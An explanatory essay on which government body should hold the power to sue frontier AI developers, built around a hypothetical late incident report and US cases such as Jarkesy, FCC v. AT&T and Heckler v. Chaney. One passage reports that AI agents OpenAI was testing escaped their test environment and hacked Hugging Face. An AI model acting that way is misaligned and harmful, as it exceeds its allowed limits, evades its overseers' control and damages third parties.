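# Who decides when the state sues a frontier AI developer: litigation authority between a safety regulator and central government

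## How a frontier developer's breach becomes a court case

Litigation authority is the legal power to start, conduct, settle and appeal court cases for the state. Not every agency that supervises an industry has it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets, can file its own suits in federal court. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees telephone companies and broadcasters, can conclude that a company broke the rules, but it needs the Department of Justice to sue for the penalty. Governments that write safety laws for artificial intelligence must also decide whether the regulator can sue on its own, and the decision matters most when a company refuses to accept the regulator's findings.

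Frontier developers are the few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general AI models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), an early proposal that went much further than any American state law enacted since, called for a process for setting safety standards, reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. For compliance, it considered a supervisory authority that could sanction breaches, and also a licence that developers would need before releasing a model. The laws of California, New York and Illinois rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Members of Congress proposed federal counterparts in 2026, including the FRONTIER Act.

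A typical frontier safety law requires a developer to publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer must also report serious incidents to a regulator within a fixed time. It may have to let an outside auditor check its compliance, and it must not make false statements about its models' risks or its safeguards.

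The law then has to attach consequences to a breach. Legislators can choose from five main ones, which differ in how soon a judge becomes involved.

| Remedy | What it does | When a court comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative fine | The regulator itself orders the developer to pay | When the developer challenges the fine or refuses to pay |
| Civil penalty | A court orders the developer to pay the state, without a criminal conviction | From the start |
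| Injunction | A court orders the developer to do something or to stop doing it | From the start |
| Emergency suspension | An order takes a model out of use at once, before a full hearing | Under some laws at the start, under others only when the developer challenges or defies the regulator's order |
| Criminal prosecution | A prosecutor charges the company or its managers with an offence | From the start, with a heavier burden of proof |

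### The late-report case

In a hypothetical case, the law gives a developer three days after discovering a serious incident to report it to the regulator, and allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day of delay. On day 0, the developer discovers that one of its models has caused such an incident. It reports the incident on day 33, 30 days late, and the model stays in public use the whole time. The maximum penalty is therefore $30 million, though a court could award much less.

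Someone at the developer makes the first decision, because outsiders cannot tell that a report is missing. Unless an employee or a journalist speaks up, the regulator learns of the incident on day 33, from the late report. Its staff must then decide whether lateness alone justifies an investigation. If they investigate, they ask for internal messages and incident logs, and may back the request with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence.

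Much of the investigation will be about when the developer discovered the incident. Suppose its engineers noticed something odd on day 0, but the company insists that it "discovered" the incident only on day 20, when a second team confirmed it. By the company's account, the report was due on day 23 and came ten days late, which lowers the maximum penalty from $30 million to $10 million. Somebody with authority to find facts has to decide which day counts as discovery.

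The next step is deciding whether to sue. A regulator with litigation authority makes this decision itself. Otherwise, it sends a referral asking another body to bring the case, usually the central law department, which conducts lawsuits for the government as a whole. In the United States, that is the Department of Justice. The department's lawyers may accept the referral, decline it, or leave it unanswered, which has much the same effect for the developer as declining it.

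If the answer is yes, someone drafts the complaint, the document that opens the lawsuit. The drafters choose which breaches to allege and what to ask for. They could seek the full $30 million, or a smaller sum plus an injunction that makes the developer fix its reporting procedures. Because the model is still in use, they also have to consider whether to ask the judge for a quick temporary order. For that they need evidence that the model is dangerous now, and evidence of late paperwork in the past is not enough.

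The developer may offer to settle at any point. Somebody on the government's side must then decide what sum is enough and whether the company has to admit the breach. Without a settlement, the case goes to judgment and the losing side decides whether to appeal. An appeal can matter far more to the state than the money at stake, because a higher court's interpretation of "discovered" would apply to every developer's later incident reports.

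California's case against OpenAI went through the first half of this sequence in the autumn of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena later that month and filed suit on November 16, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described the subpoena as additional questions within a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering with little more than public information and redacted messages. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and surrender profits from them,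 the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The suit came 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. One office investigated, decided to sue and chose the remedies, so the case could not stall while one set of officials referred it to another. The office sued under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition law, which shows that a frontier safety law need not be the only route to court for whoever holds the power to sue.

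### Why an American regulator may be unable to fine on its own

A legislature might try to avoid most of this by letting the regulator impose an administrative fine, as the European Commission can under the European Union's AI Act. In the United States, the Constitution limits this option, at least for some breaches. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law" over more than twenty dollars. These are the kinds of claims that English courts of law tried with juries, as opposed to claims in courts of equity, which sat without juries and typically issued orders rather than awarding money.

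The leading case is *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a defendant has a right to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. The SEC had accused George Jarkesy, an investment adviser, and his firm, Patriot28, of misleading investors in two funds that had raised about $24 million. Since 2010, Congress had let the SEC seek such penalties either in federal court, where a jury finds the facts, or in-house, where the commission or a judge on its own staff finds them and a court later reviews those findings with deference. The SEC kept the case in-house and imposed a $300,000 penalty.

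The majority first asked whether the claim was "legal in nature". It found that it was, mainly because only courts of law could award money meant to punish or deter, rather than merely to restore what someone had lost. The close likeness between securities fraud and common-law fraud confirmed this. The majority then considered an exception for "public rights", a loosely defined group of matters, such as customs, immigration and public benefits, that the executive and legislature could historically settle without courts. It held that the case fell outside the exception. But it did not overrule *Atlas Roofing*, a 1977 decision that had let an agency penalise employers under workplace safety law without a jury. It distinguished that case on the ground that Congress had there created duties unknown to the common law.

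In the late-report case, the first step favours the developer because a penalty of $1 million a day is plainly punitive. The second step is open. The duty to file an incident report had no equivalent in the lawsuits of eighteenth-century England, and it looks much more like a workplace safety rule than like fraud. A federal appeals court took a similar view in July 2025, when it upheld a $1,900 penalty that the Federal Aviation Administration had imposed for a breach of packaging rules for hazardous materials. Mondaq's *From ALJs To Article III* reports that the judges treated those rules as "technical prescriptions" within the public-rights exception. It is unclear whether other courts would extend that reasoning to a penalty of $30 million.

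If the developer had instead knowingly published a false claim about its safeguards, the charge would resemble fraud, and *Jarkesy* would strongly support a jury trial. A court could therefore uphold a statute's fining power for late reports but strike down the same power for knowingly false claims, which the drafters presumably cared about more.

The Seventh Amendment does not bind the states, but most state constitutions have their own jury guarantees. Corso (2026), in *Pa. Justices To Hear Jarkesy-Like Appeal Of Securities Fine*, reported that Pennsylvania's highest court had joined at least two others in agreeing to hear challenges to state agencies' in-house enforcement. So a state regulator cannot assume that fines it imposes in-house will survive a challenge either.

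### Orders that a company may ignore

In June 2026 the justices returned to the subject in a dispute over mobile customers' location data. The FCC had concluded that AT&T and Verizon failed to protect the data and issued forfeiture orders (monetary penalties) of roughly $57 million and $47 million. The companies paid, then argued in the appeals courts that they should have had a jury.

The FCC begins with a notice describing the suspected violation. The company answers in writing, and the commission then issues an order setting the penalty. If the company does not pay, the commission can refer the matter to the Department of Justice, which "may—but need not" sue within five years of the order. At trial, the government must prove its whole case anew, and the commission's findings carry no weight.

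The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by eight votes to one in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026). It held that the orders are lawful without a jury because they do not oblige anyone to pay. The commission cannot seize assets to collect, interest does not accrue, and the commission may not hold an unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. The order's only legal effect is to allow the Department of Justice to sue. The Court decided *Jarkesy* differently because the SEC could collect its penalties at once, for instance by garnishing wages. Justice Thomas, the lone dissenter, accepted this reading for the future but objected that the orders had looked compulsory when the companies paid. He added that no carrier had by then received a jury trial in one of these collection suits.

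If the AI regulator had the FCC's powers, the late-report case would look rather different. The regulator could investigate for months and issue a carefully reasoned order for the full $30 million, and the developer could lawfully decline to pay. If the Department of Justice did not sue within five years, the developer would keep its money, and the question of its right to a jury would never arise.

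The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, drew a similar lesson in *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The paper cites a count of at least eleven other federal statutes with comparable procedures and suggests that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait to be sued. Even after an agency has found a violation, the Department of Justice could decline the case because its staff are busy, the evidence looks weak or it has other priorities. Some commentators think the extra workload will be small. The law firm FBT Gibbons noted in *Supreme Court Opinion on FCC Penalties* that the department had issued no formal policy on how it would choose cases.

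A legislature need not route every case through the Department of Justice. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees hydropower among other things, can assess a penalty under one of its procedures and file the suit itself if the company has not paid within 60 days. The court still hears the case afresh, but the commission's lawyers, rather than the department's, decide whether to bring it. The Congressional Research Service lists this power to sue without the department, called independent litigating authority, as an option for Congress. Another possible design would let the company choose between an agency hearing and a court, which would spare the state a lawsuit only when the company chose the agency.

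A regulator that needs someone else's consent to sue is in a weaker position well before any trial. Say the developer's lawyers expect an award of $20 million if the state wins, and put the chance of a win at 80 percent. If a suit is certain, the expected loss is $16 million, and an offer to settle for $12 million looks attractive. If they believe that the central law department takes up only one referral in four, the expected loss for the same breach and evidence drops to $4 million, and the offer looks far too high. Legal costs and bad publicity would push the developer towards settling in either case. The regulator has even less room to bargain when it wants an injunction but cannot apply for one itself, because the model stays in use while it persuades somebody who can.

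A legislature can let either the central law department or the regulator decide whether to sue. If the law department decides, the government takes one position in court on what the law means and on how hard to press a company that other departments also deal with. The regulator knows the technology and the details of the case, but a legislature that gives it the decision must accept that it will sometimes sue when the rest of the government would rather it did not.

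## The decisions that make up litigation authority

Whether to sue is the best known of several decisions in a government lawsuit. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt issued an executive order transferring to the Department of Justice the decisions about whether and how to prosecute, defend, compromise, appeal or abandon a case (quoted in the department's *The Attorney General's Role as Chief Litigator for the United States*, 1982). Congress has given some agencies a few of these powers and others nearly all of them. In the late-report case, there are eight such powers to assign.

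| Power | What its holder decides in the late-report case |
|---|---|
| Enforcing a demand for documents | Whether to ask a judge to make the developer produce incident logs that it has withheld |
| Filing | Whether to open a lawsuit over the 30 days of delay |
| Choosing defendants and arguments | Whether to sue the parent company too, and whether to argue that discovery came on day 0 |
| Settling | Whether to take $12 million and end the case |
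| Appealing | Whether to challenge a ruling that discovery came on day 20 |
| Appearing in the highest court | Whether to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, and what to argue there |
| Defending the regulator | How to respond if the developer sues first and attacks the three-day deadline itself |
| Prosecuting crimes | Whether to charge a manager who told staff to delete the logs |

Suppose Congress lets the regulator enforce its own document demands and file its own suits, but settlements need the approval of the Justice Department's civil lawyers. Only the Solicitor General, the department official who controls most federal cases in the Supreme Court, can authorise an appeal. The regulator sues and would accept the developer's offer of $12 million, but the civil lawyers think it too low and refuse. At trial the judge decides that the developer discovered the incident on day 20 and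 awards $4 million. The regulator wants to appeal because the ruling gives every developer a reason to delay confirming incidents. The Solicitor General considers the facts too messy for a test case and lets the ruling stand. The regulator needed no permission to sue, but other officials decided whether to settle and whether to appeal. Other offices could hold the remaining powers. A local federal prosecutor would decide whether to charge the manager, and department lawyers who had never met the regulator's staff might defend the three-day deadline.

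Real statutes divide litigation authority just as finely. The Access Board, a federal body that sets accessibility standards, can appear in any civil case except in the Supreme Court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer* (2014). The National Credit Union Administration can act without the Justice Department only to dissolve a federal credit union. *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* (Datla and Revesz, 2013) found that the Environmental Protection Agency could sue on its own over only a few violations of one chemicals law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, could bring most of its own cases, and could go to the Supreme Court if the Justice Department declined to represent it. All these exceptions concern civil cases, so even a regulator with every civil power in the table would have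 to leave any criminal case against the manager who ordered the deletion to federal prosecutors.

Litigation authority includes the power to ask a judge to enforce a subpoena that a company has ignored. By default, federal law reserves both lawsuits and "securing evidence" for them to the Justice Department. Without an exception, a regulator's investigation could stall before the regulator knew enough to refer a case.

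Control over the arguments matters because agencies and the Justice Department often disagree about what a statute means. Datla and Revesz cite a study by the law professor Margaret Lemos that found some conflict between the Solicitor General and the agency in roughly 27 percent of Supreme Court cases about an agency's reading of a statute. The choice of argument can also hurt a regulator that wins. If the developer challenged the three-day deadline, the department might argue only that the developer had sued too early. The court could dismiss the case on that ground, leaving the regulator unsure whether its deadline was valid.

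### Other kinds of independence

People often call an agency "independent" without saying which of its powers or protections they mean. The Congressional Research Service treats litigation authority as one of six common marks of independence. The other five are:

- removal protection, which lets the president dismiss the agency's head only for stated causes;
- a board or commission in place of a single head;
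- freedom to send Congress testimony and draft bills without White House clearance;
- exemption from White House review of new rules;
- a budget request that reaches Congress directly or without White House changes.

An agency can count as independent without having all six.

Datla and Revesz reviewed the statutes of 81 federal agencies to see how often such features occur together. By their lists, 11 of the 23 agencies with explicit removal protection had full or partial litigation authority (48 percent), as did 18 of the 58 without such protection (31 percent). Protected agencies were somewhat more likely to have the power to sue, but more than half of them lacked it.

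The counts are crude, since they treat the Environmental Protection Agency's handful of chemicals cases like the SEC's much broader powers. They also depend on where one puts agencies such as the SEC, whose statute does not mention removal but whose commissioners have protection according to a lower court. Moving the SEC and two similar commissions into the protected group would give 14 of 26 against 15 of 55. The gap widens, but nearly half of the protected agencies still cannot sue. Four well-known regulators show how the features combined in 2013:

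| Agency | Removal protection in its statute | Could decide cases in-house | Had at least some litigation authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Yes | Yes | No |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | No | Yes | Yes |
| Federal Communications Commission | No | Yes | No |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is probably the closest of the four to an AI safety regulator. It oversees a dangerous technology, writes binding rules for the industry and holds its own hearings. Datla and Revesz classified it as having no litigation authority. Rulemaking power would let an AI regulator define "discovered", and a power to impose administrative fines would let it penalise a developer for missing the 30-day deadline, but neither would let its lawyers take the developer to court.

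An agency's source of funding does not determine its litigation authority either. The Postal Regulatory Commission funds itself but has no litigation authority, while the FTC has relatively broad litigation authority even though it sends its budget request through the White House like an ordinary department.

An agency can employ lawyers to advise, investigate and run in-house proceedings without having any right to appear in court for the state. A statute that says an agency may "sue and be sued" does not always settle whether it has that right. In its 1982 memorandum, the Department of Justice argued that such clauses did not free two government corporations, the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, from the Attorney General's supervision. It added that he had merely not objected so far when they ran their own cases. Datla and Revesz nevertheless count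 both among the agencies with litigation authority, based on later court decisions.

Removal protection, which the Supreme Court took up again in *Trump v. Slaughter*, can affect how freely an agency uses its litigation authority, though an agency can have either without the other. For example, during his last months in office, George H. W. Bush threatened to remove the governors of the US Postal Service, who had removal protection, in a dispute over whether the service could litigate without the Justice Department. A trial court temporarily blocked him, and an appeals court later held that the service could.

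### An agency that could not petition the Supreme Court

An agency can hold nearly all the powers of litigation and still lose its case because it lacks the last one. This happened to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Federal Election Commission v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994). The commission had sued the political fund of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group, and won in the trial court. On October 22, 1993, an appeals court reversed on a ground that threatened the commission itself. It held that Congress had violated the separation of powers by giving the commission non-voting members who represented the Senate and the House.

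The commission had 90 days, until January 20, 1994, to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. It filed its petition on January 18 without seeking the Solicitor General's permission. In March the justices asked the government whether the commission could represent itself before the Court. In late May the government answered that it could not, but the Solicitor General tried to save the case by authorising the petition in a letter dated May 26.

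The Court held, by seven votes to one, that the commission had needed permission and that the letter came too late. The campaign finance statute empowered the commission to "initiate", "defend" or "appeal" civil actions. Nobody disputed that this covered the trial and appeals courts. But the statute did not mention petitions to the Supreme Court, while two provisions on public money for presidential campaigns did. Because Congress had enacted one of those provisions in the same 1974 legislation, the majority concluded that the omission was deliberate. The commission pointed out that it had represented itself in the Supreme Court several times before, but the majority replied that nobody had challenged the Court's jurisdiction in those cases.

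The Solicitor General's letter of May 26 came too late to authorize the petition, because a person who approves an act after the event must still be able to perform it at the time of approval. The filing deadline had passed 126 days earlier, so he could no longer have filed a petition himself. If late approval counted, he could extend a deadline set by Congress whenever he liked. The Court dismissed the petition, which left the appeals court's ruling in place, and did not consider whether the commission's membership was lawful.

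Justice Stevens, the lone dissenter, thought the majority had ignored why the commission existed. Congress created it after Watergate, less than a year after the Solicitor General, as acting Attorney General, had carried out President Nixon's order to fire the special prosecutor who was seeking his tapes. Stevens doubted that Congress would then have made the new commission depend on the Solicitor General's approval. The majority accepted that Congress had feared the Justice Department would overlook offences by the president's own party. It did not think this showed that Congress meant to give up the Solicitor General's control of Supreme Court cases, where his office takes a broader view of the government's interests than a single agency does.

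The FEC now states on its website that it must seek the Solicitor General's authorisation in such cases, and the Solicitor General can refuse. In a 2001 letter to the Senate's legal counsel, the Department of Justice reported that the Solicitor General had decided not to petition in a later case between the commission and the NRA.

An AI regulator with a statutory power to "bring and appeal" civil actions could have the same problem. A trial court might accept its reading of "discovered" and an appeals court might reject it. The regulator would then have 90 days to persuade the Solicitor General that the question merited Supreme Court review. Congress could avoid this by adding a sentence that lets the regulator petition the Court itself, as it did for cases about the presidential campaign funds.

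### The power not to sue

The authority to sue includes the authority not to, and American courts rarely examine the reasons for a decision not to sue. In the leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas had complained to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the states planned to execute them with drugs the agency had approved only for medical uses. They argued that untrained staff would probably give the injections and that death might be slow and painful. They wanted the agency to put warnings on the labels, seize the drugs from prisons and recommend prosecutions.

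The FDA's commissioner refused, saying he doubted that he had jurisdiction. He added that he would have declined to act even if he had it, because the agency generally acted in this area only against a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud. An appeals court found the refusal irrational, but the Supreme Court reversed without dissent.

Federal law normally lets people harmed by an agency's action or inaction ask a court to review it, except in matters "committed to agency discretion by law". The Supreme Court held that a refusal to enforce presumptively falls within this exception. Judges need a standard for assessing a decision, and many statutes set out what companies must not do but not when the agency should pursue them. The Court added that the choice often involves balancing factors within the agency's own expertise. A dissenting judge in the appeals court had made a similar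 point about the agency's limited resources and compared its choice to a prosecutor's.

If people harmed by the late-reported incident asked a court to order the regulator to sue the developer, the judge would check whether the safety law specifies when the regulator must sue. Their request would almost certainly fail if the law provides only that the regulator "may" seek a civil penalty.

Congress can overcome the presumption by limiting the agency's discretion and giving courts a usable standard, but hints are not enough. The FDA had once issued a policy statement that it was "obligated" to investigate certain unapproved uses of drugs, but this did not persuade the Court. Nor did the FDA's statute, which excused the agency from reporting minor violations for prosecution and so might imply a duty to investigate major ones.

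Justice Marshall agreed only with the result. According to ELR's *Heckler v. Chaney*, a summary of the opinions, he thought the majority had invented its presumption. He preferred ordinary review for abuse of discretion, which most refusals to enforce would survive. *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney* (Sunstein, 1985) set out several grounds on which courts could still review a failure to enforce, but such challenges are hard to win. A Department of Justice brief describes a case in which petitioners wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to take enforcement action. An appeals court found no usable standard in the Atomic Energy Act or the commission's regulations, and rejected the claim that the commission had abdicated its responsibilities.

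Critics have accused administrations of both parties of using this freedom to weaken laws without amending them. The Congressional Research Service (2014) quotes the legal scholar Zachary Price, who wrote that officials under George W. Bush seem to have deliberately gone easy on breaches of some environmental, product safety and civil rights laws. Critics also accused the Clinton administration of neglecting gun safety laws and the Reagan administration of deliberately failing to enforce antitrust statutes.

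A frontier safety law might allow three days for an incident report, while the official who decides on lawsuits has few lawyers and privately resolves to sue only when a report is more than 30 days late. After a few years, the developers' lawyers would notice that no suit had ever followed a shorter delay and advise their clients accordingly. The working deadline would then be 33 days, which the developer in the late-report case has just met. Legislators would have to amend the statute and defend their votes to reach the same result openly. The official's rule may be a sensible way to use a small staff, but people outside the office can't judge that because they haven't seen the rule.

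If a lawsuit needs both the regulator's referral and the central law department's consent, the more lenient of the two determines how late a developer's report can be before the state sues. For example, when the regulator refers every report more than ten days late but the department sues only after 30, a developer can be up to 30 days late without being sued. A legislature could require a suit, or published reasons for not suing, whenever a report is more than 14 days late. Courts would then have a standard to apply, but the regulator would have less freedom to save its lawyers for more dangerous breaches.

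## Control by the central law department

An American federal agency cannot sue anyone unless Congress has given it that power. Three sections of title 28 of the US Code create this default. Under section 516, only Justice Department officers may conduct lawsuits in which the United States or one of its agencies is a party or has an interest. Under section 519, the Attorney General supervises these cases and directs the US attorneys, who run the department's offices in each federal court district. Section 518 puts the Attorney General and the Solicitor General in charge of the government's cases in the Supreme Court. Executive departments cannot avoid these rules by hiring outside lawyers for a lawsuit, because a provision elsewhere in the Code forbids their heads to do so and tells them to refer the matter to the Justice Department.

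Sections 516 and 519 both begin "Except as otherwise authorized by law", and agencies that sue on their own rely on those words. Courts have read the exception narrowly, as the Department of Justice pointed out in its 1982 memorandum on the Attorney General's role. Some judges held that a power to "bring a civil action" or "invoke the aid of a court" did not free an agency from the department's control. Wording is safer if it names who will conduct the litigation. The National Labor Relations Board's statute, for example, lets the board's own attorneys "appear for and represent the Board in any case in court". A provision that an AI regulator "may bring a civil action for a penalty", with nothing more, could therefore unintentionally leave the regulator's lawsuits under central control.

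### From referral to complaint

Under central control, the regulator's lawyers prepare cases, but the central law department decides whether to file them. In *Litigating Authority for the FDA*, Daval describes the usual process at the FDA. An inspector who finds a violation reports it to the part of the agency responsible for that product, which passes it to the agency's Office of Chief Counsel. Lawyers there review the evidence and prepare a referral, which they can send to the Consumer Protection Branch, the Justice Department headquarters unit that oversees FDA cases, or to the US attorney's office for the district where the violation occurred. A Justice Department lawyer reviews the file, discusses it with the FDA and, if satisfied, files the complaint. The FDA's lawyers may sit at the counsel table in court, but the department's lawyers decide which arguments go in the briefs.

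The department can decline a referral, or narrow it by dropping a defendant or a charge. Once a case is open, the department can settle or abandon the claim, and it decides whether to appeal a defeat. In 1982 the Department of Justice described the Attorney General's discretion to compromise or abandon claims as virtually absolute. An Attorney General may turn down a case that conflicts with the administration's national policies, even if the government would probably win. The power to settle can also exceed the agency's own. In 1934 Attorney General Homer Cummings concluded that he could settle certain income tax cases that the department responsible for them could not.

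### What the department owes a regulator that disagrees

The Department of Justice accepted in its memorandum that the Attorney General must keep representing the agency for as long as the interests of the United States are at stake, even after a falling-out that would usually allow a private lawyer to resign. The Department also accepted that the Attorney General should generally defer to the agency's policy judgments, because the agency knows its field, but the Attorney General makes the legal judgments.

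In the late-report case, this division between legal and policy questions would give less guidance than it seems to. The meaning of "discovered" is a legal question and how early a regulator needs to hear about a dangerous model is a policy question, but answering one largely decides the other. The department addressed this by keeping the final judgment for the Attorney General. It wrote that an agency's wishes must give way when the agency wants to evade the law, sue another agency, or win a result that helps its own narrow field without regard to the government's broader interests. A department lawyer could argue that almost any serious disagreement with an agency meets the last condition.

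The central law department sometimes lets an agency's lawyers run cases under a written agreement. In 1982, Labor Department lawyers ordinarily handled appeals under the federal wage law under such an agreement, while the Attorney General kept the right to step in. The Department of Justice complained that agencies with these agreements sometimes negotiated settlements, or told companies that they would not sue, without asking it first. Reversing those decisions afterwards caused confusion and ill will. An AI regulator on good terms with the department might therefore run most of its own cases without any statutory power to do so, but only until the department ended the agreement.

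### The argument for one government position

Congress created the Justice Department in 1870, partly to stop paying expensive outside lawyers and partly to make the government's positions on federal law uniform. Defenders of central control have since added other reasons, and a legislature could accept only some of them.

Uniformity matters to the government as well as to the companies it sues. In the late-report case, the regulator wants "discovered" to mean the day an engineer first noticed something odd. But some federal statutes start the limitations period for the government's own lawsuits on the day an official learns of the wrongdoing, and in those cases the government usually wants a later date. A department that handles both kinds of case may notice this conflict, which the regulator has little reason to look for.

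The law professors Neal Devins and Michael Herz think defenders exaggerate this benefit. In a 2003 article quoted by Daval, they call the agency a "captive client" because it cannot choose other lawyers, and they argue that the government already contradicts itself in court. They put the risk of greater inconsistency at "nil". That seems too confident, since two offices that interpret a statute separately will sometimes disagree. But they found no evidence that central control reduces contradictions, and the department struggles to coordinate even its own US attorneys.

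A regulator's defeat can also hurt agencies that had no part in the case. Suppose an appeals court rejects the AI regulator's reading of "discovered" because it thinks judges should interpret every ambiguous penalty statute in the defendant's favour. Defendants could then cite that ruling against other agencies that seek penalties in the court's region. The department can try to prevent this by settling, or by waiting for a case with better facts. Daval replies that harmful precedents come mainly from appeals, so Congress could require an agency to consult the department only at that stage. The legal scholars Robert Glicksman and Richard Levy have also argued that judges reviewing an agency rely mostly on earlier cases about the same agency, which would limit the harm to others.

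The department's caution can also hurt the regulator. A former department lawyer told Daval that in *Heckler v. Chaney*, the dispute over execution drugs, the department made the FDA rely on its discretion not to enforce. That argument won and has protected other agencies ever since. But the FDA had first wanted to argue about the scope of its statute, and the Supreme Court never ruled on that. A new AI regulator would need early rulings on what its statute means, so department lawyers who kept winning on other grounds would be of limited help.

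Central control may also protect the government's reputation with judges. Zeppos (1998), a law professor who had worked on the department's civil appeals from 1982 to 1987, argues in *Department of Justice Litigation* that judges take the department's arguments seriously because it drops weak cases before they reach court. Zeppos compares this reputation to a shared pasture, because every agency benefits from it but is tempted to risk it on a doubtful case that matters only to itself. Without a gatekeeper, on this account, judges would have to work out which of more than a hundred agencies screened their cases properly. If they could not tell, they would stop giving any agency the benefit of the doubt.

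An agency that sues on its own could try to earn a separate reputation with judges, but it would need to appear before the same ones regularly. The SEC may appear often enough in the federal appeals court in Washington to do this. Zeppos doubted that an agency that rarely litigates would hold back its weak cases, since it could not expect judges to reward its restraint later. An AI regulator that supervises a handful of frontier developers might file only one or two cases a year.

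Zeppos still had reservations about the system. In 1997 the department paid new lawyers $38,330, or about $46,000 if they had spent a year or so assisting a judge, while large Washington firms paid around $75,000. It attracted good graduates by giving them important cases almost at once, and it usually staffed a civil case with one lawyer and one supervisor. Because agencies cannot use other lawyers, the department can make up for thin staffing by choosing the stronger cases, which harms the agencies whose cases it refuses. Its high success rate is therefore partly a result of selection, and is weak evidence of how it would have done with the others.

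Defenders also value a second opinion, because after two years of investigating a company, a regulator's staff may no longer notice the weaknesses in their own case. One former department lawyer warned Daval of "tunnel vision and groupthink" among agency lawyers, and of their getting lost in technical detail. But in an AI case, the technical detail may decide the outcome. Whether a model's odd behaviour on day 0 amounted to an incident depends on how engineers test such models and what their logs record, and a newcomer might need months to learn this. Devins and Herz add that lawyers also learn courtroom skills on the job. If agencies ran their own lawsuits, they would hire litigators and improve. Judges already dismiss weak cases, and a regulator might reasonably accept a few defeats to deter more companies.

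Finally, central control lets voters who think the government is suing the wrong companies hold the president responsible, because the Attorney General answers to the president. This works reasonably well for lawsuits, which are public. It works badly when a referral goes unanswered while the department handles fraud and immigration cases, because people outside the two offices may never learn of the referral. The former officials Daval interviewed seldom mentioned the president, and career lawyers seem to make most of these choices, guided by the habits of their own offices. Some legislators would want a safety regulator to be independent of the president anyway.

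### A change of position in the Supreme Court

The Harris Funeral Homes case shows how requiring the government to take a single position can affect an agency that has already won in court. In 2013 a Michigan funeral home fired Aimee Stephens, a funeral director, after she told its owner that she was transgender and would begin living as a woman. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination, used its own lawyers to sue the company, arguing that the dismissal was sex discrimination. A federal appeals court agreed in March 2018.

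The company then went to the Supreme Court. By statute, the commission's own attorneys can represent it in other courts, but only the Attorney General can conduct its Supreme Court cases. The Justice Department therefore formally represented the commission, which had won in the appeals court, but told the justices that the appeals court had misread the law and asked them to reverse. In June 2020 the Court ruled six to three for Stephens, in the decision known as *Bostock v. Clayton County*.

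Central control did give the government one position before the justices, but the department had not always held it. In 2014 the department read the statute much as the commission did, and it changed its reading in 2017 under a new administration. Central control can keep agencies aligned with each other at any given time, but it also lets one election change the position of all of them. Supporters could fairly answer that elections are supposed to change policy, and that the department changed sides openly, in a signed brief. The Court rejected the department's reading, but that does not settle who should have chosen the government's argument.

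Stephens could still defend the appeals court's ruling because she had joined the case as a party. If an AI regulator won its argument about "discovered" and the department then changed sides, there might be no other party to defend the ruling, and the Supreme Court might have to appoint an outside lawyer to do so.

### Disagreements over FDA cases

The most detailed evidence on how central control works day to day comes from interviews Daval conducted in 2021. Daval identified 43 former government lawyers from published work, web searches and the suggestions of early interviewees, and emailed each of them once. Twenty agreed to talk, one declined and 22 did not reply. Ten had worked as FDA litigators and ten had handled food and drug cases at the Justice Department; one of the twenty had served at both. Daval interviewed them by telephone for 67 minutes on average, working from a list of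 questions but free to follow up on the answers. Daval promised anonymity, did not record the calls, sorted the answers by theme and let participants correct their quotations.

Fourteen responses mentioned that the department declined cases, though nine described refusals as rare. One former FDA lawyer estimated that it turned down 30 percent. The number of refusals understates the department's influence, because FDA lawyers learned not to waste time on cases they expected it to reject. Some complained more about delay than refusals. The FDA would give a company a deadline, but when it passed, the FDA's lawyer had no power to file and could wait anywhere from days to months.

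The two offices also wanted different cases. FDA lawyers cared most about unsafe or badly made products, while Department lawyers cared more about fraud, which brings large settlements and publicity. Department lawyers also favoured suits against companies that promoted drugs for uses the FDA had not approved. One former FDA lawyer guessed that the agency, left to itself, would pursue perhaps a fifth of those promotion and fraud cases. Others expected it to bring many more small cases, such as seizures of contaminated goods. One predicted that it would bring at least twice as many cases overall.

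Daval found that the department was sometimes keener to sue than the agency, though scholars had generally assumed the opposite. In eight responses, participants described department lawyers bringing food and drug cases without asking the FDA, or over its protests, although most of the former department lawyers found this hard to imagine. Five participants brought up the prosecution of Farinella over bottles of salad dressing, in which the prosecutor had confused the sell-by date with the expiry date. In 2009 an appeals court threw out the conviction and rebuked the prosecutor. In another case, the FDA found manufacturing flaws but, for public health reasons, told the company to carry on. The department then opened a criminal investigation, and the FDA had to persuade it not to prosecute.

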